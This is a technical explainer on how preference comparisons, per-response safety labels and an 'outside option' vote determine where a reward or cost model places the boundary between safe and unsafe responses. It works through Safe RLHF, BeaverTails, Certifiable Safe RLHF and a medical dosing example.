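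For the 5,168 comparisons with the necessary data on both responses, the researchers checked whether the clinician had rated the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The last column of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| Criterion | Chosen response rated lower | Chosen response rated lower or equal | Chosen response rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
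| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 58.5% |

In 19.8% of the comparisons, the chosen response was no better on any criterion the clinician rated. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

The middle column includes pairs with equal ratings, so two excellent responses that both score +2 count as "no better", as do two dangerous ones that both score −2. Harmlessness ratings were equal in 42% of comparisons, so something else decided those votes. In the other 58%, clinicians chose the more harmless response 93% of the time (54 out of 58). The 93% may be too high, because each clinician both voted and rated, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit the vote.

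To find out what else decided the votes, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict them from different features. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't help and approaches 1 when they predict every vote. Accuracy and harmlessness ratings gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588. All the features together gave only 0.731, so the two groups overlap a lot. A complete answer may also be safer, for example because it includes a warning that a shorter one leaves out. Because of this overlap, the small difference between the two scores can't show which group matters more to clinicians.

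Comparisons between whole language models are weaker evidence. The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models did not all answer the same questions, and the researchers warn against comparing these figures directly. They also report a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation across the 12 models in their table is close to zero.

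Failure rates differ so much between medical specialties that the choice of prompts for the labelled sample can affect the test result. Clinicians found a failure of accuracy or harmlessness in 89.9% of responses about heart traces (ECGs), but in only 0.5% of those about endocrinology. Almost any filter would look good on a sample drawn mostly from endocrinology, because there would be few failures for it to miss.

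Elhassan and colleagues reversed the vote whenever a clinician had chosen the response rated lower for harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model. Even if clinicians had always chosen the safer response, the model's scores would only have ranked the responses, without identifying the boundary between safe and unsafe ones. In this study the boundary comes from the rating scale, on which −1 means failure.

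### Step 4: Count the pairs with matching labels

The developer can have annotators label each response in a random sample of training pairs as safe or unsafe. When both responses in a pair are safe, or both are unsafe, the preference vote between them gives no information about the boundary.

Pairs in which both responses are safe or both are unsafe can make up most of a dataset. If a share q of responses is safe and the two labels in a pair are independent, the share of pairs with matching labels is q² + (1 − q)². When 90% of responses are safe, 82% of pairs match. Out of 500 pairs, about 405 would have two safe responses, 5 would have two unsafe responses and 90 would have one of each. When 99% of responses are safe, 98% of pairs match, so 100,000 comparisons might include only about 2,000 between a safe response and an unsafe one.

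The developer should also count how often annotators preferred the safe response in the mixed pairs. If they often preferred the unsafe one, this would help explain poor ranking in step 3. If they nearly always preferred the safe one, the ranking should be better, but the developer would still need the labels to set the boundary.

Some datasets already have part of this information. Rho and Lee (*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, 2025) point out that annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark a pair as "Neither response is valid", but that its creators removed those pairs before training. Anyone with access to the raw annotations can count those pairs without paying for new labels.

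Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, has collected similar judgements on a much larger scale. A visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Of these votes, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. To compute Bradley-Terry ratings, the researchers counted either vote as half a win for each model, so two good responses had the same effect as two bad ones.

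*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also treats all draws as one outcome in three arena datasets, where draws made up roughly 30–40% of votes. Draws were more common on very easy prompts (risk ratio 1.37), which the researchers attribute to both models succeeding. But combining all draws hides how often both models failed. A developer with arena-style data should therefore keep draws where both models succeeded separate from draws where both failed.

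The "both are bad" votes also show that people's standards can change while their comparisons stay the same. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed and found that, for the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, that share rose by 1.91 points a month while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so data on winners alone would not have revealed the change.

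The rise also appeared among voters whom the researchers could follow over time, at 1.90 points a month, so changes in who was voting do not fully explain it. We can't tell from the votes whether people had raised their standards or were reading more closely. The votes also aren't safety labels, since a response can be bad because it is useless rather than unsafe.

Safety labels are absolute judgements too, so they may drift in the same way. The developer should collect them within a short period, or include a fixed set of responses in every round to measure any drift. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on 18 models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not involve it and subtracted that drift from its results, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

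An AI judge may not replace the annotators well. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to compare pairs of responses. The model declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn prompts, even though a tie could also mean that both responses were poor. A developer who uses an AI judge should have it label each response separately and check a sample of its labels against human ones.

### Step 5: Run best-of-N where acceptable responses are rare

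The developer finally tests the reward model on prompts that the language model usually answers badly. Suppose that 5% of its responses to a prompt are acceptable. A single draw is unacceptable with probability 0.95, so 16 independent draws are all unacceptable with probability

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44.

Best-of-16 returns one of the 16 responses even when all of them are unacceptable. With a reward model that ranked every response perfectly, the user would therefore still get an unacceptable response 44% of the time. The table gives this probability for other cases.

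| Share of responses that are acceptable | No acceptable response in 4 draws | In 16 draws | In 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 3% | less than 0.1% |

If 5% of the responses to a prompt are acceptable, 16 draws have a 44% chance of containing no acceptable response, and it takes 90 draws to bring that chance below 1%. If the 5% is an average over many prompts, the chance for 16 draws is at least 44%. For example, if 10% of responses are acceptable on half the prompts and none are acceptable on the other half, 16 draws contain no acceptable response 59% of the time, and drawing more responses helps only on the first half.

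Rho and Lee use a statistical test to find prompts for which fewer than 5% of responses are acceptable. They draw 150 responses to each prompt, and at their 1% significance level, a prompt qualifies only if at most one of those responses is acceptable. They count the acceptable responses with a reward model whose zero score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Zero has no such meaning in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so a developer using one would need human labels for all 150 responses.

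Another method takes less work because it reuses the labels from step 1. The developer removes the safe responses to each prompt, leaving sets where the right decision is to return nothing. Best-of-N will return an unsafe response from each set, so the developer measures the highest score in each one. For the filter to work, these scores have to be lower than the highest scores in the original sets that included a safe response.

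In the invented example from step 3, the highest scores are 6, 2 and −2 when the safe responses are present, and 4, 0 and −4 after the developer removes them. A cut-off high enough to reject the unsafe response that scores 4 also rejects the safe responses that score 2 and −2. The developer should run this check with the same N that the finished system will use, because the highest score among unsafe responses tends to rise as N grows.

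## Adding a safety label to each response

Safety labels that a developer collects to test a reward model can also help train one. If each response in a comparison has its own label, one network can learn from the comparisons how far apart the responses' scores should be, and from the labels where to set zero, the boundary between safe and unsafe. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University developed this method in *Safe RLHF* (2023) and called the network a cost model. Its score rises with harmfulness, so safe responses should score below zero and unsafe ones above it. Researchers are still extending the method's data and debating its loss function.

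The cost model measures only harmfulness. A separate reward model learns helpfulness from its own comparisons, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A fluent answer that recommends an overdose can therefore get a high reward without lowering its cost.

### Labels first, then two rankings

Dai and colleagues split the annotation into two stages. In the first stage, an annotator checks a prompt and one response together against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and misinformation about safety. The annotator labels the response safe only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second stage, the annotator ranks two responses to the same prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. For example, a clear recipe for an illegal drug would rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

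Annotators seem to be more consistent when they rank helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. All three figures are modest, since two people guessing at random would agree half the time. The gain may also depend on the data. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, used the same two stages on a dataset with 361,903 comparisons, but its annotators agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness rankings and 60.91% of harmlessness rankings.

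The BeaverTails annotators agreed much more often on the safety labels, at 81.68%. This is compatible with the finding by Shah and colleagues that people compare more reliably than they score, because a safe-or-unsafe label with a written checklist is a far coarser judgement than a number on a long scale, and it can be hard to say which of two harmful answers is worse. The labels are still noisy. If annotators make independent random mistakes, 81.68% agreement means that each gets about one label in ten wrong.

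The meaning of the boundary also depends on the checklist. None of the 14 categories mentions medical advice, so annotators would have to label a response that recommends an overdose for a child as misinformation about safety, and some might not think to do so. The developer of the dosing chatbot should add a category for medical errors before collecting labels. Otherwise the model may accurately learn a boundary that ignores dosing errors.

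### The cost model's loss

The cost model gives each prompt x and response y a number C(x, y). Dai and colleagues write y_w for the response that the annotator judged more harmful and y_l for the other one, so the "winner" here is the worse response. Each response also has a sign s, which is +1 if its label is unsafe and −1 if its label is safe. A pair contributes

loss = −log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w C(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l C(x, y_l)).

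The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to harmfulness. The other two terms decrease as each response's score moves further from zero in the direction that matches its safety label.

An offset b(x) still cancels in the ranking term, but not in the label terms, which contain only one cost each. Suppose response B in the dosing example has a cost of −0.5 and a safe label, and response C has a cost of 0.5 and an unsafe label. The ranking term is 0.31 and the label terms are 0.47 each, so the loss is 1.26. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.31. B's label term rises to 2.58 because its cost is now positive despite its safe label, C's falls to 0.03, and the total loss rises to 2.92. The labels therefore determine where zero falls, and the comparisons affect it only through the gaps between costs.

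### A label as a comparison with an imaginary response

The label terms look like an ordinary classifier's loss attached to a Bradley-Terry model. Dai and colleagues show that they are also Bradley-Terry terms. Imagine a response y₀ to the same prompt that lies exactly on the boundary, and set its cost to zero. The model then predicts that an annotator will judge y more harmful than y₀ with probability

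σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y₀)) = σ(C(x, y)).

An annotator who labels y unsafe is in effect judging it more harmful than y₀, which has probability σ(C(x, y)). An annotator who labels y safe is judging it less harmful, which has probability σ(−C(x, y)). The expression σ(s C(x, y)) in the label terms covers both cases. Each annotated pair therefore amounts to three comparisons: y_w with y_l, y_w with y₀, and y_l with y₀, although nobody has to write y₀ or show it to an annotator.

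Unlike an ordinary reward score, the cost can therefore be converted into the predicted share of annotators who would label a response unsafe, which is 73% at a cost of 1 and 50% at a cost of 0. Because y₀ has a cost of 0 on every prompt, the labels also give costs on different prompts the same zero point.

The argument assumes that annotators are equally decisive when ranking responses and when labelling them safe or unsafe. A cost gap of 1 predicts a 73–27 split, whether the gap is between two real responses or between a response and y₀. If people are much surer about labels than about rankings, as the BeaverTails agreement figures suggest, no single set of costs will fit both exactly. A developer could multiply the cost by a fitted constant in the label terms, which would make the predicted labels more decisive without moving the boundary between safe and unsafe from zero.

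### What labels do in the two worlds

Labels can separate the two worlds that comparisons could not. Suppose the annotators rank the four dosing responses by harmlessness and the fitted gaps are the same as before. The costs are then −2 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and 1 for D, plus an unknown offset b. In the mixed world, annotators label A and B safe and C and D unsafe. Holding the gaps fixed, the label loss is lowest when

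σ(b − 2) + σ(b − 1) = σ(−b) + σ(−1 − b).

The left side is the total downward pull of the two safe responses, and the right side is the total upward pull of the two unsafe ones. The two sides are equal at b = 0.5, which gives costs of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. These are the true acceptability levels with their signs reversed, and B passes.

In the dangerous world, annotators label all four responses unsafe. Every label then favours higher costs, so the loss keeps falling as b grows. One label per response shows that the boundary lies below A's cost but not how far below. Several annotators per response would make it possible to estimate that distance. If 62% of them label A unsafe, 82% B, 92% C and 97% D, the best offset is 2.5 and A's cost is 0.5. With one label or several, the filter blocks all four responses.

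Labels on borderline responses give the most information about where zero is. If the gaps are already known, a label's information about the offset is σ(C)(1 − σ(C)), which is 0.25 for a response on the boundary and 0.045 for one with a cost of 3. A borderline label therefore gives between five and six times as much information as a label on a flagrantly unsafe response. A hundred borderline labels would locate a single shared offset with a standard error of 0.2, but four labels on one prompt would leave a standard error of at least 1, which is as large as the gap between A and B. Locating each prompt's offset separately would take too many labels, so the network has to generalize from some prompts to others.

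### How well cost models predict labels and rankings

Dai and colleagues trained their policy in three rounds and fitted a new cost model in each. They also fitted a unified model to balanced data from all three rounds.

| Accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two responses by harmfulness | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Predicting the safety label from the cost's sign | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

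The second row matters more for a filter. Its score uses zero as the cut-off for every prompt, so large differences between the prompts' offsets would lower the score. In the smaller BeaverTails release, where 57.32% of responses were unsafe, a model that flagged everything would score only 57%. A score of 85% or more is therefore good evidence that the same zero cut-off works across responses, at least for data of the same kind.

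Label accuracy fell by 11 points after the first round. In the second round, the researchers began adding prompts they had written to make the current policy misbehave. They also began penalising large costs, so the fall could come from harder data, the penalty or both.

The cost model that Ji and colleagues trained on BeaverTails correctly predicted 95.62% of safety labels and 74.37% of rankings. These figures are so close to those from Dai and colleagues' first round that they probably describe the same model and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

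The cost model's ranking accuracy of about 74% could come mostly from separating safe responses from unsafe ones. The BeaverTails rules always rank safe responses above unsafe ones for harmlessness, so the labels determine the ranking in a mixed pair. If the two labels in a pair were independent, 49% of the pairs in the smaller BeaverTails release would be mixed. A hypothetical model that knew every label and guessed on the remaining pairs would rank 49% + 25.5% ≈ 74% of pairs correctly, about the same as the cost model. Labels on the same prompt are probably correlated, which would lower the hypothetical model's accuracy, but the overall figure still doesn't show whether the cost model can tell a slight overdose from a massive one. To check this, a developer would need the ranking accuracy on pairs with matching labels.

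### Do the rankings help?

Rankings could help training because all unsafe responses get the same label. If a policy produces only responses C and D, both unsafe, ranking C as safer because its overdose is smaller gives the policy a direction in which to improve. Dai and colleagues make this argument for keeping rankings alongside labels, which let training adjust how much weight to put on safety.

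They tested the idea by replacing the cost model with a plain safety classifier and using its logits (its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities) as the cost. This improved the policy's harmlessness much less. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues ran a similar test with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. The cost was either the highest or the mean of the 14 probabilities. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's responses with those of the original model, Alpaca-7B.

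| Source of the cost during training | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Mean of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |

The missing rankings are only one possible reason the cost model did clearly better. Averaging probabilities across the 14 categories may be another, since a response that certainly belongs to one category and no other gets a cost of 1/14, or 0.07, while one with a 10% probability in every category gets 0.10. Taking the highest probability instead fixes this, but probabilities flatten out near 1. Logits of 3 and 6 become probabilities of 0.95 and 0.998, so a policy gains almost nothing by moving from a terrible response to a bad one.

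Logits don't flatten in this way, so Dai and colleagues' version of the test is the more convincing of the two. An even cleaner test would train the same network on the same responses twice, once with the full loss and once with only the label terms.

### Adding levels of severity

Labels can also distinguish between unsafe responses by how harmful they are. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides safety labels for 265,000 responses, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. People can deal with minor harm on their own. Moderate harm can injure or kill individuals and requires professional or government help. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources.

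By these definitions, an overdose that kills one child is a moderate harm. The levels measure how widely the harm spreads, so a medical chatbot that blocked only "severe" responses would still allow responses that recommend fatal doses. All three levels are unsafe, so adding them does not change the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

A classifier trained on these labels told safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy and wrongly flagged 7.65% of the safe ones. It was less reliable at judging severity, assigning the correct level to 47% of minor-harm responses, 85% of moderate ones and 64% of severe ones. It may have assigned the others to a different unsafe level rather than labeling them safe, so these figures don't show how often it accepted unsafe responses.

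Ji and colleagues also checked their cost model's zero against people's judgements. Annotators graded the safety of responses on a scale where 3 or lower meant unsafe, and the model's cost crossed zero between grades 3 and 4. This is encouraging because the zero matched a judgement that people had made in a different format. However, the result is little evidence of the value of rankings, because the paper describes the model as trained with a pairwise ranking loss but prints a formula that contains only the two label terms.

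### Training on labels alone

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues make the main case against the ranking term in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025). They argue that comparisons can push safe responses over the boundary, and that Dai and colleagues' cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one of their examples, that model gives an unsafe score to a response that calls social engineering dangerous and tells the user not to attempt it.

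Their own cost model is a classifier built by fine-tuning the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, with a new output layer, on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. The data include many harmless responses that contain sensitive words. Annotators label a response unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user intended. The model outputs the probability that a response is unsafe.

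To compare the two cost models, Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, generated one response to each with Safe RLHF's policy and one with their own, and scored every response with both cost models. Human experts judged whether the responses that each cost model accepted were safe.

| Policy that wrote the responses | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Labels only | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
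| Safe RLHF | Rankings and labels | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Labels only | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Rankings and labels | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |

An accepted response was about equally likely to be safe under either model, but the models differed in what they rejected. The experts confirmed at least 714 safe responses from the Safe RLHF policy, and the older cost model accepted only 86 safe ones, so it rejected at least 628. It would be almost useless as a filter at this cut-off. The result doesn't show whether it also ranked responses poorly. If the safe responses still had lower costs than the unsafe ones, a higher cut-off would have let the model accept many more of them.

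The pattern was similar on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Pandit and colleagues' score gives 70% of the weight to correct results on the harmless prompts and 30% to correct refusals on the harmful ones. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, the label-only model scored 0.91 and the older model 0.07. The older model got only 18 of the 250 harmless cases and 14 of the 200 harmful ones right, which would make sense if it flagged nearly everything, including polite refusals. The human verdicts scored a similar 0.89, but the humans and the label-only model may have disagreed on individual responses.

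The two cost models differed in their starting model and training data as well as their loss. Dai and colleagues started from the original LLaMA-7B and trained on a large set of ranked and labelled responses. Pandit and colleagues started from a later chat model and chose training data to correct overreactions to sensitive words. Either the starting model or the training data could account for much of the improvement on XSTest, which tests for the same overreactions.

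Pandit and colleagues removed one of these differences by retraining their classifier on the Safe RLHF data. On 1,000 test responses, the retrained classifier correctly labelled 444 of the 466 safe ones and 526 of the 534 unsafe ones, for an accuracy of 97.0%. The older cost model caught all 534 unsafe responses but also labelled 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe, for an accuracy of 57.8%.

The 57.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the 85–96% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test data. If the ranking term generally pushed safe responses above zero, their measurements should have shown it too. The two teams may have used different versions of the cost model, formatted the prompts differently or applied different cut-offs. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the 57.8% is weak evidence against the loss function itself.

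Replacing only the cost model in Safe RLHF with a label-only classifier raised the share of responses that human reviewers judged safe from 64.0% to 75.3%. A label-only classifier can evidently be a good training signal, even though the classifiers in the earlier Peking University experiments were not.

Pandit and colleagues also report that 82% of the Safe RLHF policy's responses to 120 adversarial prompts were unsafe, compared with 12% for their own policy. But they scored the responses with their own cost model, and they had trained their policy to score well on it.

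### A counterexample with five responses

The theoretical argument against rankings is based on the number of pairs growing faster than the number of labels as responses are added. Five responses to a prompt, for example, have five labels but form ten pairs. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the ranking terms will eventually outweigh the label terms.

Take two safe responses, y₁ and y₂, and suppose annotators always judge y₂ the more harmful. Fix the cost of y₁ at C₁ = −0.9. If the loss has N ranking terms and K label terms for y₂, the part that depends on its cost C₂ is

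L(C₂) = −N log σ(C₂ + 0.9) − K log σ(−C₂).

The ranking terms push C₂ up and the label terms push it down. Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(C₂) = (N/K) σ(−0.9 − C₂).

With N = 10 and K = 5, the ratio is 2. Pandit and colleagues put the solution at about 0.1, and solving the equation exactly gives 0.12. The model would therefore classify y₂ as unsafe even though every annotator labelled it safe.

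The algebra is right, but the example counts each label once per response. In Dai and colleagues' loss, every pair has a label term for each of its two responses, so ten pairs have ten ranking terms and twenty label terms. Each comparison involving y₂ therefore adds one label term for y₂, and the ratio N/K is 1 however many responses there are. The equation becomes σ(C₂) = σ(−0.9 − C₂), which gives C₂ = −0.45, halfway between y₁ and the boundary. For C₂ to cross zero, N/K would have to exceed (1 + e^0.9)/2, or about 1.73.

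The BeaverTails loss comes closer to the counterexample. As Ji and colleagues print it, the loss averages the ranking term over pairs and the label term over single responses. Each of K responses then has a label weight of 1/K, while its K − 1 comparisons have a combined weight of 2/K. The comparisons have twice the label's weight, which is enough to push y₂ over zero if C₁ stays at −0.9. This ratio doesn't change as K grows, so more comparisons don't make the problem worse.

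The example also depends on holding C₁ fixed, but real training changes both costs. The label on y₁ pushes C₁ down, and so does the ranking, because y₁ is the less harmful response. As C₁ falls, the gap between the costs widens and the ranking term pushes less on C₂. For example, if C₂ = −t and C₁ = −2t, every term in the loss approaches zero as t grows, whatever the ratio. When C₁ is free, the loss therefore has no minimum at finite costs, and the costs that bring it towards zero put both responses on the safe side.

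A penalty on large costs makes the minimum finite. Dai and colleagues used no such penalty in their first round and a coefficient of 0.01 on the average squared cost afterwards. With that coefficient and one ranking term per label term, the minimum for these two responses is at about C₁ = −5.5 and C₂ = −2.5. Doubling the weight of the ranking moves C₂ only to −2.4. A coefficient of 1 would stop C₁ from falling far, and any ratio of ranking weight to label weight above about 1.6 would then push y₂ over the boundary.

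| Treatment of C₁ | Ranking terms per label term | C₂ at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at −0.9 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Fixed at −0.9 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Free, no penalty | Any | No finite minimum |
| Free, penalty coefficient 0.01 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Free, penalty coefficient 0.01 | 2 | −2.4 |

A second example in the same paper has the simpler problem that it puts the safe response in the place of y_w, which in Dai and colleagues' notation is the more harmful one. The safe response has a cost of −0.92 and the unsafe one a cost of 2.61. Both costs are on the correct side of zero, but the paper reports a loss of 12.2, which Pandit and colleagues take as a sign that the loss penalizes safe responses too heavily. With the responses in the right places, the loss is only 0.44.

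### When rankings can override labels

Rankings and labels need not conflict. If the annotations are consistent and the network is flexible enough, the network can score every safe response below zero and every unsafe one above it, while still ordering the responses correctly on each side. Rankings can move a safe response above zero only when something prevents the network from doing this.

Noisy judgements are one such obstacle, because they stop the costs from spreading out indefinitely. Suppose 20% of annotators label y₁ unsafe, 40% label y₂ unsafe, and 95% judge y₂ the more harmful of the two. Fitting the labels alone gives costs of −1.39 and −0.41, a gap of 0.98, but matching the ranking requires a gap of 2.94. With equal weights on each term, the best compromise puts y₂ at −0.08, just below the safety boundary of zero. Doubling the ranking weight moves y₂ exactly to zero, and any further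 increase makes the model reject it even though most annotators consider it safe.

The weights therefore matter most for borderline responses. A developer can easily get them wrong when only a sample of the responses is labelled and those labels are added to a much larger set of comparisons. With one label for every 20 comparisons, the ranking terms would dominate unless the developer gave each label more weight.

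A network with limited capacity creates a similar conflict. If it can't distinguish a warning about overdosing from a recommendation to overdose, it must give both nearly the same cost. Comparisons in which the warning loses to an even safer answer then raise that shared cost. But the unsafe labels on the recommendations raise it too, so a classifier trained on labels alone can also misclassify the warning as unsafe. An overreaction to sensitive words therefore doesn't by itself show that the rankings caused it.

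A developer can find out why the cost model wrongly flags some safe responses by examining those responses. If ranking pressure is the cause, annotators will often have judged most of them more harmful than other safe responses, and retraining with a lower weight on the ranking term should bring their scores back below zero. If most of them contain alarming words, regardless of how they fared in comparisons, the developer needs more labelled examples of harmless responses that use those words.

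## Letting annotators reject every response

Training a cost model requires a safety label for each response and a ranking of the pair. Rho and Lee get both kinds of information from a single question, which lets annotators choose the first response, choose the second or reject both. They call the third answer the outside option, a term from economics that also covers a shopper's choice to buy nothing. The developer can then use the share of annotators who reject both responses to decide where to set zero on the cost scale.

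### The choice model

Rho and Lee adapt the economist Daniel McFadden's discrete-choice model. Each option's utility to the annotator is a fixed score plus random noise, and the annotator picks the option with the highest utility. The fixed score is r_i for response y_i to prompt x, and C(x) for rejecting every response. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)).

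Response y_i wins with utility u if its own utility is u and every other option's utility is lower. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probability of the second gives

e^(r_i) e^(−u) exp(−S e^(−u)),

where S is the sum of e^score over all the options, including e^(C(x)) for rejecting. Integrating over every possible u leaves

P(y_i) = e^(r_i) / S.

With two responses and no outside option, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With the outside option, dividing the top and bottom by e^(C(x)) and writing R(x, y_i) = r_i − C(x) gives

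P(y_i) = e^(R(x, y_i)) / (1 + Σ_j e^(R(x, y_j))) and P(reject) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j e^(R(x, y_j))).

The 1 in each denominator is e^0, because the outside option's score is now C(x) − C(x) = 0. Dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R(x, y_i) = ln[P(y_i) / P(reject)].

The score is therefore the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything. Both probabilities can be estimated from votes, so unlimited votes on a prompt would determine the score of every response to it, including the offset that ordinary comparisons do not determine.

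Suppose two responses score 1.2 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 3.32 and 0.61, and adding 1 for the option to reject both gives a denominator of 4.93. Annotators choose the first response with probability 0.67, the second with probability 0.12, and reject both with probability 0.20. The scores can be recovered from these probabilities, since ln(0.67/0.20) ≈ 1.2 and ln(0.12/0.20) ≈ −0.5. If the developer added 3 to both scores, the odds between the two responses would stay the same, but the predicted share of rejections would drop from 20% to about 1%, which would not match the annotators' votes.

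We can also use the outside option to distinguish the two worlds in the dosing example. Suppose annotators see responses B and C and reject both when neither dose seems safe.

| | Choose B | Choose C | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed world (B at 0.5, C at −0.5) | 51% | 19% | 31% |
| Dangerous world (B at −1.5, C at −2.5) | 17% | 6% | 77% |

B beats C at odds of 2.72 to 1 in both worlds, so an ordinary comparison, which could reveal only those odds, can't distinguish the two worlds, but the rejections show which one the parent is in.

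When an annotator sees only one response, the model reduces to P(accept) = σ(R), the same formula as for a safety label.

### Training on the votes

A developer can keep the same network and change only the loss. If the annotator chooses y_i, the loss is

−R(x, y_i) + ln(1 + Σ_j e^(R(x, y_j))),

and if the annotator rejects everything, only the second term remains. With scores of 1.2 and −0.5, the loss is 0.39 when the annotator chooses the first response, 2.09 for the second and 1.59 for a rejection.

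Each vote changes a response's score by the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. A vote for the first response raises its score by 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 and lowers the other's by 0.12. Rejecting both lowers their scores by 0.67 and 0.12, so the response with the higher predicted probability falls further.

If annotators never reject a pair, the loss keeps falling as all the scores rise together, so the zero point is again undetermined. Rare rejections give only an imprecise estimate of it, as do labels on flagrantly unsafe responses. If annotators reject only 1% of the pairs, it takes about 2,500 votes to estimate an offset shared by all the scores as precisely as 100 borderline labels would.

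Rho and Lee suggest that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model may be enough when rejections are very rare, because nearly every response is then good. That is reasonable advice for improving average quality, but not for a safety filter, which exists to catch the rare bad response.

Another drawback of the single vote is that it doesn't label the losing response as safe or unsafe. Suppose 90% of responses are safe, the two responses in a pair are independent, and annotators always choose a safe response when there is one. Among 10,000 pairs, about 100 have two unsafe responses, and the annotators reject those. Another 1,800 pairs have one unsafe response, which loses and can't be distinguished from a safe response that lost to a better one. The votes therefore identify only 200 of the 2,000 unsafe responses.

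*Hidden Consensus* (2026), a study of what forced choices leave out, avoided this loss by asking 20 participants to mark each response acceptable or not. They saw three responses at a time and could accept several or reject all three. Their 321 sittings produced 963 judgements, 625 of them "acceptable". Asking them to choose one response or none would have produced 321 votes.

### What zero means

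C(x) is the annotators' tolerance for imperfect responses to a particular prompt. Rho and Lee expect it to vary. For example, annotators would reject responses more readily for a factual question that demands precision than for a creative prompt. The network learns R directly, without a separate estimate of C(x), and a positive score means the response meets the standard the annotators applied to that prompt.

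That standard isn't necessarily safety. An annotator who judges whether a response answers the question may reject "ring a pharmacist" and accept a fluent answer with the wrong dose. The developer has to state the standard in the instructions and apply it both to choosing a response and to rejecting them all. If annotators choose the more helpful response but reject only when both are unsafe, a helpful overdose can beat a safe but dull answer, and the vote will count in the loss as evidence that the overdose is above zero. A better instruction is "choose the safer response, or neither if neither is safe".

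Small differences in how the reject option is worded can move the zero a long way. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators six options for how strongly they preferred one response, plus "Neither response is valid". Annotators were to use the last option only when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. A model fitted to those votes would give nearly worthless responses a score around zero, so many dangerous answers would score above it.

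Another dataset's label combined rejection with abstention. Annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could mark a pair "Both bad / cannot judge", which covered wrong answers, malformed answers and items that nobody could judge reliably. That is harmless in an audit of finished models, but it would distort an outside-option model. In the example with scores of 1.2 and −0.5, suppose 10% of annotators can't judge the pair and have to use the same label. The apparent rejection rate then rises from 20% to 28%, and the better response's score falls from 1.2 to 0.76. A separate "can't judge" button would let the developer exclude those votes.

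### Why rejections must not be rebalanced

Suppose annotators choose the first response 40% of the time, choose the second 40% of the time and reject both 20% of the time. Developers often balance the classes before training a classifier, so they may be tempted to duplicate rejections until each answer makes up a third of the data. Rho and Lee warn against this, citing a 1977 result by the econometricians Charles Manski and Steven Lerman. If Q is an answer's true share of the votes and H is its share after resampling, the fitted score becomes

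R′(x, y_i) = R(x, y_i) + ln[H(i)/Q(i)] − ln[H(0)/Q(0)],

where 0 stands for rejecting. In this case the shift is ln(0.333/0.4) − ln(0.333/0.2) = −0.18 − 0.51 = −0.69, or −ln 2. Resampling has doubled the number of rejections for every vote in favour of a response, so every score falls by the logarithm of 2. A response with a true score of +0.5 now scores −0.19, and the filter wrongly rejects it.

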